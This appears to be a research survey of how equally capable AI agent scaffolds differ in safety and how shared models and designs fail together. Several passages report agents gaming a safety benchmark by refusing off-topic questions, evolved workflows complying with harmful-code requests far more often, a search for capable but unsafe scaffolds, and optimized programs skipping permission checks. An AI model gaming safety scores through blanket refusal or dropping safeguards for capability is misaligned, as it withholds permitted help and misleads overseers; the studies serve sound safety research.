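Two models with the same score can disagree on many cases. If each gets 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong and they never miss the same one, they disagree on 20% of the questions, which *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) gives as the upper limit. Models with the same score can also differ in safety. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) cites work in which equally accurate models differed greatly in how well they withstood inputs designed to fool them.

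Very different agent designs can also score almost the same. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares coding scaffolds running on Claude Opus 4.5. A scaffold of about 100 lines of Python scored 76.8%, and a far more elaborate one scored 77.6%. With the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, so the set of nearly equal designs may be growing as models improve.

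In *ReCreate* (2026), five scaffolds running on GPT-4o attempted to fix the same 300 software problems. The best solved 147, and the other four each solved between 102 and 119. Together they solved 184, but only 52 problems were solved by all five. Some of this variation is chance, because the same scaffold would also solve somewhat different problems if it were run twice.

Noisy scoring makes the set larger still, because a search can't reliably tell apart designs that score within a few points of each other.

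Counting the designs that score nearly the same doesn't measure how much they differ. Apicella and colleagues trained groups of 100 neural networks, varying one source of randomness at a time. Changing the starting weights often produced fewer near-best networks than changing the order of the training data, but the near-best networks it produced disagreed with each other more. Researchers therefore have to measure differences in safety directly.

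### How much equally capable designs differ in safety

Rosser and Foerster (2025), in *AgentBreeder*, built a search for scaffolds that are both capable and safe. It starts with the seven hand-made designs from ADAS and repeats these steps for 20 generations:

1. Score each new scaffold on one capability benchmark and one safety benchmark.
2. Compute an embedding of each scaffold's name and code, and group scaffolds with similar embeddings into clusters.
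3. Find the Pareto front of capability and safety within each cluster. The scaffolds on these fronts are the elites.
4. Draw one or two elites at random. A meta-agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, edits a single elite or combines a pair.
5. Add ten new scaffolds made this way to the population.

The clusters work like the niches in a quality-diversity archive, except that the search redraws them every generation. For each edit, the program picks a random instruction from a hand-written list. Seven of these instructions concern safety, such as one to add an agent that reviews the ethics of an answer.

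The safety benchmark consists of harmful requests reworded to get past a model's defences. A judge model marks each response against questions based on Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Rosser and Foerster also measured helpfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. They ran a separate search for each of three capability benchmarks and tested the results on 250 new samples per benchmark. All figures are percentages.

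| Capability benchmark | Scaffold | Capability | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | most capable | 85.2 | 54.0 | 81.2 |
| | safest | 84.0 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
| Reading comprehension (DROP) | most capable | 79.0 | 46.4 | 88.0 |
| | safest | 62.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | most capable | 39.2 | 52.0 | 57.6 |
| | safest | 31.2 | 95.2 | 49.6 |
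| | best overall | 36.8 | 49.2 | 86.8 |

The two MMLU scaffolds differ in capability by only 1.2 points, or three questions out of 250, but in safety by 30.4 points, or 76 requests. Each capability score has a margin of error of 4.4 points, so anyone who looked only at capability would have had no good reason to prefer one scaffold over the other. They would probably have chosen the less safe one for its slightly higher score.

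Results on the other two benchmarks are less encouraging. On reading comprehension, the safest scaffold scored 17 points below the most capable one and below six of the seven hand-made designs. On science, the safest scaffold got its safety score by refusing questions. Its helpfulness score was 49.6, against 85 to 87 for the hand-made designs. Rosser and Foerster found that scaffolds can game the safety benchmark by replying that they can't help with any question outside their subject, and they excluded such scaffolds when naming the best overall.

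Refusals may also explain part of the MMLU result, because the safest scaffold there was about ten points less helpful than the hand-made designs. A large safety gap would still remain, but it is less certain that the designs are equally capable outside the capability benchmark.

Rosser and Foerster report an average safety gain of 79.4% over the safest hand-made design, which scored 40.8. This is the average of relative gains of 111% on reading comprehension, 107% on MMLU and 21% on science. The science gain is only 8.4 points and could be due to chance.

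Stronger evidence that equally capable designs differ comes from scaffolds that nobody had selected for safety. Rosser and Foerster tested several on GPT-4o mini, with 500 samples per benchmark:

| Scaffold | MMLU | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made design 1 | 80.2 | 31.2 |
| Hand-made design 2 | 82.6 | 17.8 |
| Hand-made design 3 | 81.2 | 55.6 |
| Found by ADAS | 80.4 | 76.4 |
| Found by AgentBreeder, scoring capability only | 82.4 | 58.0 |

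The MMLU scores lie within 2.4 points of each other, less than the margin of error for any one of them, while the safety scores span almost 60 points.

Some of that range may come from how safety was measured. In another experiment, Rosser and Foerster reversed the scoring of the safety benchmark, so that unsafe responses earned points. Subtracting those scores from 100 should roughly reproduce the original safety scores, and it does so to within 8 points for six of the seven hand-made designs. The seventh, which assigns expert roles to its agents, comes out at 53.6 instead of 18.0, so something other than the design must have changed between the two tests.

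The reversed scoring was part of a search for scaffolds that are capable but unsafe. After ten generations, the search's least safe scaffold scored 81.6 for harm, compared with 76.8 for the worst hand-made design. Each score has a margin of error of 4.8 points, so the search may not have found anything worse than what it started with. Rosser and Foerster still conclude that unsafe scaffolds are easier to find than safe ones. The most capable scaffold from the same run scored only 26.0 for harm.

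A much larger study found smaller differences. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks, with 60,112 scored responses in all. The benchmarks cover social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and whether a model refuses the right requests. Each model answered directly and through three ordinary scaffolds:

| Scaffold | How it works | Change in safety score |
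|---|---|---|
| ReAct | alternates between reasoning and simple tools | −0.8 points |
| Critic | a second call reviews the answer and may prompt a revision | −0.8 points |
| Map-reduce | splits the task into parts, answers each separately and combines the results | −7.3 points |

The choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in results, and the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. Even the map-reduce result may be partly an artefact, because most of the questions were multiple choice and the calls that handled the separate parts usually didn't receive the answer options. Gringras found that the format alone can change a safety score by 5 to 20 points.

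These averages don't rule out large differences between designs. Gringras tested three standard scaffolds, whereas Rosser and Foerster picked extremes from about 200 evolved ones. The tests also differ, because most of Gringras's questions aren't designed to trick the model into doing harm. But Gringras's results show that a typical change of scaffold may have little effect on safety.

A scaffold that is safer with one model may be less safe with another. On the same sycophancy questions, the map-reduce scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A search would therefore have to repeat its safety tests whenever the model changes.

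### Whether capability scores ignore safety

If safety has no effect on which designs a search selects when it scores only capability, the selected designs should on average be about as safe as other designs with similar scores.

In AgentBreeder's capability-only runs, the three winners scored 39.4, 58.0 and 43.8 for safety, compared with 31.2, 17.8 and 55.6 for the three hand-made designs tested alongside them. Rosser and Foerster call the gain modest and conclude that leaving safety out of the objective doesn't strongly push designs toward or away from safety. The winners from ADAS, which also scored designs only on capability, were safer still, at 57.0, 76.4 and 61.0. With so few designs, it is hard to tell a real tendency from luck.

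In a second test, *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) used Meta-Harness to improve coding agents on two secure-programming benchmarks, which check both whether a program works and whether it withstands a known attack. When the search scored only whether programs worked, security rose by 3.3 and 3.6 points on the tasks used in the search but fell by 3.4 and 7.1 points on unfamiliar kinds of task. Each set had only 28 to 30 tasks, so each change amounts to one or two tasks, and the results don't show a clear trend.

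One experiment did find a large effect. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, ran AFlow for 20 rounds on short programming exercises using Qwen2.5-72B. They then tested the original one-step workflow and the best evolved one on requests for harmful code. The original refused 36.3% of the requests and the evolved workflow refused 5.6%, while the share of successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

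The harmless-looking evolved workflow writes three solutions independently, and a final step chooses the best. Shao and colleagues found that this step tended to favour more detailed solutions, which could be more dangerous when the request was harmful. In one case, it chose code that could do harm over code that only imitated harm.

A simple calculation shows how much such a step could matter. If the model refuses 36.3% of the time, the three attempts are independent, and the final step always prefers an answer to a refusal, then the workflow refuses only when all three attempts do:

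0.363³ ≈ 0.048, or 4.8%.

That is close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues measured, but the match may be a coincidence. Attempts at the same request are not really independent, since a model that refuses once will probably refuse again.

This matters for narrow searches because voting and similar steps are among the designs they return most often. But combining several answers doesn't always make an agent less safe. Among Rosser and Foerster's hand-made designs, one that votes over several attempts was 6 points less safe than one that reasons once in the main tests, but 6 points safer in the tests with reversed scoring. Shao and colleagues' result comes from a single search with a single model, and a final step that votes may behave differently from one that looks for the most complete answer.

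The experiment still shows why selecting agents by a capability score may favour less safe designs. An ordinary programming benchmark contains no requests that an agent ought to refuse, so a refusal can only lose points. Selection then favours any step that makes refusals rarer. Adding an instruction to the final step to consider safety helped only a little, and attacks still succeeded 77.5% of the time.

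Safety checks that take time or block useful actions face the same pressure. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar effect, which it calls a ratchet, in agents that build up a library of tools. A dangerous tool that proves useful stays in the library for all later generations. Selection may also favour safety by chance, for example if a step that catches wrong answers also catches harmful ones. The claim that capability scores don't depend on safety is therefore roughly true for some benchmarks and wrong for others.

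### Whether a wider search would find them

Suppose one in five high-scoring designs is safe, and safety is unrelated to score. A search that returns one design has a 20% chance of returning a safe one. Among five really different designs, the chance that at least one is safe is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, and among ten it is 89%. Fifty variants of one design would raise the chance little above 20%.

Someone still has to test those designs for safety and choose one based on the results. If the search returns only the highest-scoring design, the chance stays at 20% no matter how many kinds of design it explored.

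AgentBreeder can't show how much variety contributes to safety, because its full version combines clusters, a safety score and edits aimed at safety. The capability-only version kept the clusters and dropped the other two. Its winners were much less safe, scoring 58.0 on MMLU and 39.4 on reading comprehension, compared with 84.4 and 86.0 for the full version. This suggests that most of the difference came from the safety score and the safety edits. Rosser and Foerster don't report a run with both of these but no clusters, which would show what the clusters added.

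AgentBreeder's comparison with ADAS is the closest to a test of variety alone, because both searches scored only capability and only AgentBreeder used clusters. The result favored ADAS, whose winners were 17 to 18 points safer on all three benchmarks. But the ADAS winners came from an earlier study that used older models. The comparison also covered only the winners, and other designs in either archive may have been safer.

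Fairness researchers have faced the same choice between widening a search and aiming it at a particular property. According to *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, some methods list all or most of the models that perform almost equally well and then compare them, while others search directly for the model with the most extreme value of the chosen property. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) takes the second approach. It sets an acceptable level of performance, such as an average default rate for a bank's loans, and finds the range of disparities between groups that models at that level can produce.

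Even searching directly for a fairer model has limits. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* reports earlier theoretical results that finding one among equally accurate models is computationally hard in general, and that a model that looks fairer during the search may not be fairer on new data.

The experiments in *Harmony Harness* also take the direct approach. The search keeps several harnesses, each for a different balance between function and security. Let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be the best function and security scores found so far, and λ₁ and λ₂ the weights for one balance. A harness *H* with scores *f*₁(*H*) and *f*₂(*H*) has the weighted shortfall

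*g*(*H*) = max( λ₁ · (*z*₁ − *f*₁(*H*)), λ₂ · (*z*₂ − *f*₂(*H*)) ),

and a new harness replaces the current one if its shortfall is smaller. Here is an invented example in which the best scores so far are 77 for function and 93 for security:

| Harness | Function | Security | Shortfall with equal weights | Shortfall with weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 60 | 16.5 | 3.3 |
| B | 70 | 73 | 10.0 | 6.3 |

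The search replaces harness A with B where function and security count equally, but keeps A where function matters most. It can therefore keep a secure harness that an ordinary ranking would place below a more functional one.

Yu and colleagues compared this method with simpler ones. The table shows the change in security from the starting harness, in percentage points. The first figure in each cell is for SecRepoBench (C and C++ projects), and the second is for BaxBench (web applications).

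| Search | Tasks used in the search | Unfamiliar kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness, function only | +3.3 / +3.6 | −3.4 / −7.1 |
| Meta-Harness, security only | +13.3 / +17.9 | +3.3 / +3.6 |
| Meta-Harness, both | +16.6 / +14.3 | +3.3 / +3.6 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, one combined score | +20.0 / +10.7 | 0.0 / +3.6 |
| Harmony Harness | +36.6 / +21.4 | +20.0 / +10.7 |

Every search that included security in its score improved security on the tasks it used. As expected from the fairness results, the older methods kept little of that gain on unfamiliar tasks, while Harmony Harness kept about half. The more secure harness also functioned better on these benchmarks.

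A further test on 357 tasks from another benchmark, CWEval, is less affected by chance. The harness evolved on BaxBench scored 89.4% for security and 89.9% for function. The same model in an ordinary coding harness, Claude Code, scored 73.9% for security and 91.9% for function. As with the MMLU pair, the two harnesses differ much more in safety than in capability.

These results don't isolate the effect of variety either, because Harmony Harness also separates general improvements from benchmark-specific ones and plans a new workflow for each task. In a comparison that kept both features, security reached 60.0% when the search scored only function, 73.3% when it added the function and security scores together, and 93.3% with the full method. The comparison tested ways of combining the scores and didn't vary how many kinds of harness the search explored. In a run without those two extra features,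 a single harness was best on both goals by the third generation, so the search no longer needed different harnesses for different balances of function and security.

A search that produces more varied code may not produce designs that vary more in safety. Yu and colleagues compared 31 scored harnesses in pairs and found almost no correlation (0.03) between how much two harnesses differed in code and how much they differed in function and security. AgentBreeder clusters designs by embeddings of their names and code, so its clusters may not separate safe designs from unsafe ones. A descriptor that measures safety directly would be more likely to preserve safe designs, but a search that uses one is no longer scoring capability alone.

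### When a safer design is already in the archive

Finding a safer design helps only if the search then uses it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, using small programs that must check permissions before acting. Each search started from a correct program and tried to make it more efficient.

One typical optimization stored the result of a permission check and repeated the check only when the user's access token changed. It passed every test. Zhang, Wang and colleagues then changed the rules so that permission could also depend on a grant from another person, who could withdraw it without changing the token. The optimized program kept acting after the grant was withdrawn, while the original, which checked every time, remained correct.

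Researchers ran 48 searches that used components of OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine. In 22 of them, the search kept an unsafe program because it had scored highly under the old rules, even though the archive also held a correct one. All 22 used GPT-5.6 Sol to write the edits. When the researchers updated the stored scores and continued the searches, all 48 ended with a program that was correct on the original tests. In tests with new combinations of events, three of these programs still behaved unsafely, compared with 25 when the old scores remained.

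Even with up-to-date tests, a search can also leave an unsafe program running. Many searches keep the current program if every proposed replacement fails, even if the current program fails too. This rule left the unsafe program running in all 14 cases where the current program and both proposals failed. Going back to the original program restored safety each time.

The choice of parent also matters. Zhang, Wang and colleagues took 42 programs that had become unsafe and had three models try to repair them over six generations. At the end, 14 were still unsafe when the models edited the failed program, compared with one when they edited the original program. Most of the difference came from one of the three models, Qwen3 Coder.

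Each of these searches began with a program known to be correct and had reliable tests for unsafe actions, advantages that a search for new agent designs usually lacks. Under those conditions, safety didn't require giving up the improvements. In a separate set of runs, searches that fully tested every program before using it ended with correct programs that cost over 43% less to run than the originals, not counting the cost of the tests.

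## Why shared models and designs can fail together

Monoculture means that many organisations rely on the same model, design or component. The name comes from farms that plant a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease. Agents that share a design may fail on the same cases more often, even though sharing it doesn't make any one of them less accurate. Their failures are correlated if they coincide more often than they would if the agents had the same error rates but failed independently.

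### Why adding agents stops helping

Suppose *n* agents attempt the same task, and each scores 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. The average score is the share of agents that fail. If *s*² is the variance of one agent's score and *r* is the correlation between any two agents, then

Var(average) = [*n*·*s*² + *n*(*n* − 1)·*r*·*s*²] / *n*² = *s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

As *n* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first stays at *r*. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives an equivalent formula for agents that vote on an answer and concludes that adding agents doesn't by itself make the majority more reliable.

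For example, if 100 agents each fail 10% of tasks, then *s*² = 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If their failures are independent, the share of agents that fail a given task has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so nearly every task has between 4 and 16 failures. With a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation is 13.7 points. The average is still ten failures per task, but many tasks have almost none, and on a few tasks a large part of the group fails.

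Dividing *s*² by this variance gives the effective number of independent agents:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The 100 agents are equivalent to 4.8 independent ones. For any positive correlation *r*, this number can't exceed 1/*r*, so here even a million agents would count as fewer than five. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to models that grade text and found that nine of them were equivalent to about two independent ones. The effective number of principles instead measures the variety of design ideas, so a hundred agents could follow fifty principles and still make mostly the same mistakes.

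### Three checkers that miss the same faults

The effective number describes an average, but the protection that several checkers give against a fault depends on the chance that all of them miss it. If three independent checkers each miss 10% of faults, the chance that all three miss a given fault is 0.1³ = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Real checkers are unlikely to be independent, because some faults are hard for all of them to spot. A beta-binomial model represents this by giving each fault its own probability of escaping a checker, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, uses this model for repeated checks inside a harness. The average miss rate is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and the correlation between two checkers is 1/(*a* + *b* + 1). A miss rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.5 therefore require *a* = 0.1 and *b*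 = 0.9. The chance that all three checkers miss a fault is

*a*/(*a* + *b*) × (*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 1) × (*a* + 2)/(*a* + *b* + 2) = 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.70 = 0.0385.

About 3.9% of faults get past all three checkers, almost 39 times as many as would get past three independent ones. The second checker misses 55% of the faults that got past the first, and the third misses 70% of those that got past both, because each check leaves a higher proportion of hard faults for the next. Ten such checkers would still miss 1.3% of faults, whereas ten independent ones would miss one in ten billion.

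The correlation alone doesn't determine how often all the checkers miss a fault. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a different model, in which agents with the same base model and prompt all succeed or fail together with probability *r* and are otherwise independent. With the same 10% miss rate and correlation of 0.5, three checkers then miss 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 5.05% of faults, and adding more checkers can't bring this below 5%.

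Han defines a checker's blind spot as the errors it never catches, and recommends changing the kind of check instead of adding more of the same. A checker from a different model family or a tool that runs the code might help. Extra checks can also do harm, because checkers reject some correct answers. If correct answers that nearly always pass are rarer than wrong answers that do, a long series of checks removes correct answers faster than wrong ones. These results are theoretical, and Han tested them only on simulated data.

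### When a better tool leaves everyone worse off

Monoculture can also do harm when nothing unusual goes wrong. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed this with two firms that each want to hire one person. Each firm can use its own recruiter or a shared algorithm. The recruiters rank the candidates independently, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

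Suppose three candidates are worth 200, 100 and 0 to either firm. The example uses the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors, in which each additional pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a constant factor. The factor is 0.5 for each recruiter, who ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and 0.46 for the algorithm, which does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

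| The firm uses | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| its recruiter | 124.1 | 122.9 |
| the algorithm | 127.7 | 123.6 |

Each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore adopt it and get 123.6 each, although they would have got 124.1 each if both had used their own recruiters. The algorithm ranks the best candidate last 12.7% of the time, and then neither firm hires that person. With two recruiters, the best candidate goes unhired only 11.6% of the time, because the second recruiter ranks the candidates independently and can correct the first one's mistake.

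Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, for any level of recruiter accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that two firms will both adopt even though it leaves them worse off in total. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the top candidate, a ranking's first choice must on average be better than its second. Second, the firm that chooses later must do better when the firm that chooses first uses a less accurate ranking.

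The loss is usually small, and it disappears if the algorithm is good enough. In the example, an algorithm with a factor of 0.40, which puts the best candidate first 64% of the time, would give each firm 126.9. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples, with three firms and four candidates, the average value falls only from about 0.552 to 0.551. In another, the loss is about 4%. The two conditions always hold in the Mallows model but not in every model of ranking errors. In one common alternative, sharing a ranking makes no difference. In some other cases, firms do better with a shared ranking than with equally accurate independent ones.

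Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when firms choose their sources of advice freely, the total value of their hires is at least half of the best achievable total. This holds for any number of firms, as long as each source is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly. Without that condition, the loss can be arbitrarily large.

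Organisations that run coding agents on their own software don't compete for the same candidates, so the paradox doesn't apply to them directly. But they have a similar incentive, because each gains by choosing the best-scoring scaffold and has little reason to consider how many others have chosen it.

### People whom every system fails

A single wrong rejection may do little harm if the next employer or bank decides differently. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, study what happens when the same people get a bad result everywhere, which they call outcome homogenization. For *k* systems, they measure it as

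*H* = (share of people whom all *k* systems fail) / (product of the *k* failure rates).

Independent failures would give a ratio of 1. The three correlated checkers would score 0.0385/0.001 = 38.5, counting faults instead of people. The ratio doesn't measure how many people are affected. Three identical systems that each fail 10% of people score 100, while three that each fail 1% score 10,000, even though they fail a tenth as many people.

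Bommasani and colleagues' component-sharing hypothesis is that systems built from the same parts, such as training data or a base model, will fail the same people more often. To test it for data, they trained small models to predict things like employment and health insurance from census records. The models were trained either all on the same people's records or each on its own random sample. Sharing the records generally led to more homogeneous outcomes, with some exceptions, but error rates stayed nearly the same, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. Comparing racial groups would also have missed most of it, because the repeated failures fell on particular individuals more than on whole groups.

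Sharing a base model gave mixed results. On photographs of faces, models trained from scratch had more homogeneous failures than models built on CLIP, a large image model, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the models trained from scratch all picked up quirks of the one set of photographs they were trained on, while CLIP's much broader training protected against this. Among text classifiers built on one language model, failures were most homogeneous when the shared model stayed unchanged and only a small final layer differed. These were simple classifiers, so the results may not carry over to agents.

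### The case for monoculture

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that monoculture is less harmful than many people suppose. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 hiring model.) They doubt that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work. If the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people without one, however firms choose. A firm that loses its first choice to a competitor hires the next person on the list, so rejection by one firm doesn't mean rejection by all.

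They illustrate this with three candidates and two firms. If every ranking is equally likely, a given candidate gets no job under 2 of the 6 possible shared rankings. With separate rankings, the candidate gets no job in 12 of the 36 combinations, so the chance is one third either way. A shared algorithm that is biased against a group could exclude all its members, but separate algorithms can also leave a group without jobs, even if no algorithm ranks the group's members last.

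This reply depends on a fixed number of places. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared ranking could be more exclusionary where nothing limits how often the same person can win, as with film awards. The number of software faults that checkers can catch isn't fixed, so when three checkers miss the same fault, they don't have to catch another in its place. The reply therefore works for hiring but not for redundant safety checks.

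They give more weight to the informational argument for variety, which is that several independent algorithms bring more information than one and can explore more. If everyone follows one algorithm that always picks the option with the best record, a good option that does badly at first may never be tried again. Separate algorithms, each learning from its own users, are less likely to all make the same mistake. In simulations, separate algorithms did better than a single one on both information and exploration, provided that the single one was about as accurate as each of the others.

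An example with bug scanners shows why that condition matters. Suppose two scanners each find 50% of the faults in a program, independently of each other. Together they find 75%, which is more than a shared scanner that finds 60% but less than one that finds 80%. If a company sold both as one product, everyone would use the same scanner, and it would find 75%. Hedden and Raghavan call this kind of combination an ensemble, and in their hiring simulations it did even better than separate algorithms. But they acknowledge that collecting all the information separate decision-makers would use may be impractical. They also point out that real alternatives tend to make similar errors, which weakens the case for variety.

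Their objections concern exclusion, people's agency and information. They mention the danger of one disease destroying a whole crop only as an analogy. This danger may be more serious for agents, since an attack that works on one copy of a scaffold may work on every copy. An ensemble doesn't remove the danger, because the step that combines the answers is also shared.

### What more models can't learn from the same data

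Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether several models trained on one dataset can avoid failing together. They study the conjunctive error, which is the probability that all *k* models get the same case wrong. They distinguish two sources of failure:

- **Random choices in training.** Another run on the same data, with a new random seed, may get the case right.
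- **The data.** If the dataset contains nothing that would help with the case, another run probably won't help.

Suppose one loan applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group that repays reliably but looks risky on paper. The probability that a training set of 1,000 people includes no one from this group is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, every model trained on the set may reject everyone in the group, however many models there are. Reducing this probability to 1% takes about 4,600 people, and each further tenfold reduction takes about 2,300 more. Cohen and colleagues prove that for some learning problems, no method can get the conjunctive error down to γ without an amount of data that grows in proportion to log(1/γ).

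When random choices cause the failures, more runs do help. Cohen and colleagues show this for methods that are replicable, meaning that with the same seed they usually give the same prediction even when trained on a different sample. If this holds with probability at least 1 − ρ, and a single run gets the case wrong with probability *q* < 1/2, then for at least a share 1 − √ρ of datasets

conjunctive error ≤ (2*q* + √ρ)ᵏ.

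With *q* = 5%, ρ = 0.01 and three runs, the bound is 0.2³ = 0.8%. Consistency leads to variety because, if the choice of data hardly affects a prediction, most errors must come from the seed, and each new seed is a new chance to be right. However, replicable methods need a lot of data, so Cohen and colleagues find it more practical to train each model on a separate part of the dataset.

The theorems concern simple classifiers, but a benchmark used to search for agents can have the same kind of gap. ADAS searched with only 32 distinct science questions. If 2% of real tasks have some awkward feature, there is about a 52% chance (0.98³²) that a random set of 32 tasks includes none of them. Several searches using such a set could then return very different agents, none of which had been tested on that feature.

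### Four causes of joint failure

Agents can fail together for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different remedy. The examples in the table are invented.

| Cause | Example with two coding agents | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model | Different scaffolds call the same model, which wrongly considers a function safe | A different model |
| Shared scaffold | Different models run in the same scaffold, which cuts off the important line of an error message | A different scaffold |
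| Shared data | Different models learned from the same faulty code, or two searches used a benchmark with the same gap | Separate data |
| Shared task difficulty | The instructions are ambiguous, and both agents guess wrong | Clearer instructions or an easier task |

Difficulty can produce correlated failures even when agents have nothing in common. Engineers worked this out long before language models, when they hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, describe a model by Eckhardt and Lee in which different teams find the same cases hard. If θ is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a given case, the chance that two such programs both fail is

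E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

Suppose two agents never fail on 90 of 100 tasks and each fail half the time on the other ten. Each has an error rate of 5%, but they fail together on 2.5% of tasks because all their failures fall on the same ten. If each agent's failures were spread evenly across all 100 tasks, they would fail together on 0.25%.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs developed in deliberately different ways, for example in different languages. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative. If one agent's ten hard tasks are all easy for the other, the two agents never fail together, which is better than if their failures were independent. Difficulty can therefore depend on the agent. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) attributes the correlation between repeated answers from one model to differences in difficulty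 between questions, but some of those questions might be easy for another model.

Sharing a base model can also make agents more likely to fail together. Suppose agents fail at some task 20% of the time with half of all possible base models and never with the other half. Three agents built on separately chosen base models fail together with probability 0.1³ = 0.1%. If they share one, the probability is 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.4%.

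An experimenter could separate the causes by running two models in each of two scaffolds and comparing pairs of agents. If agents that share only a scaffold fail together more often than agents that share neither scaffold nor model, the scaffold is probably responsible. The same comparison works for the model. When agents that share neither fail together, the cause could still be the task or overlapping training data, which are much harder to tell apart. Kohli tried to isolate the effect of difficulty by sorting questions by how much 100 people disagreed about them. Difficulty measured this way explained only a small part of the panel's lost accuracy, but the questions people disagree about may not be the ones that models find hard.

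For *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents write 48 versions of a program from one specification, using five harnesses and three programming languages, and ran them on a million test inputs. At least two versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, so the task was an important cause. But no model ran in more than one harness, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the harness from that of the model.

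A wider search over agent designs mainly addresses the problem of shared scaffolds. Shah and Kathrotia report that common failures depend on the harness, which suggests that varying the scaffold could matter. But if two organisations run the same model in very different scaffolds, their agents can still make the same mistakes.

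## Shared failures measured in language models and agents

Multiple-choice tests make it easy to measure how often different models make the same mistake, because they record which wrong answer each model chose. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's has answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm has answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

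On Helm, the average pair of models gave the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions both missed. Models choosing at random among the three wrong options would have agreed on 33%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average pair agreed on 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. A few pairs gave nearly identical answers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 agreed on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues know of no published connection between them.

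Unrelated models can share wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Suppose that when either of two unrelated models errs, it picks the most plausible of three wrong options 75% of the time and each of the others 12.5% of the time. The two models would then give the same answer on 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 59% of the questions they both get wrong. The 60% on Helm could therefore arise without any hidden link between the models. Such agreement still limits voting, because a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters make.

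### Why accurate models err more alike

Kim and colleagues also looked at which pairs of models agreed most. On Helm, predicted agreement is 13.5 percentage points higher when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, but only 2.2 points higher when they come from the same company. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy adds 5.0 points, a shared company 6.6 and a shared base architecture 7.6.

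The reason is unclear, and the leaderboard data can't distinguish between the possible explanations. An accurate model gets the ordinary questions right, so a larger share of its errors may be on questions with one very tempting wrong answer. Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect, because two good models would both give the correct answer and be marked wrong. Kim and colleagues also point to research showing that different models represent text internally in similar ways.

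Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each of several companies to judge other models. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A design search that uses a model as its judge could likewise favour designs that repeat the judge's mistakes.

In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs. Kim and colleagues used the ratings to simulate firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked people at random, the share would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Every firm had the same job description and some applicants were probably unsuitable, so not all of this exclusion is error.

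### Adjusting for difficult questions

Models can fail together simply because some questions are hard. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, published by Future Shock, tried to remove this effect from the results of 395 models on 27,842 questions. Before the adjustment, the median agreement between two models was 0.498, on a scale where 0 means they fail together no more often than expected from their error rates. After the adjustment, the median correlation was −0.018.

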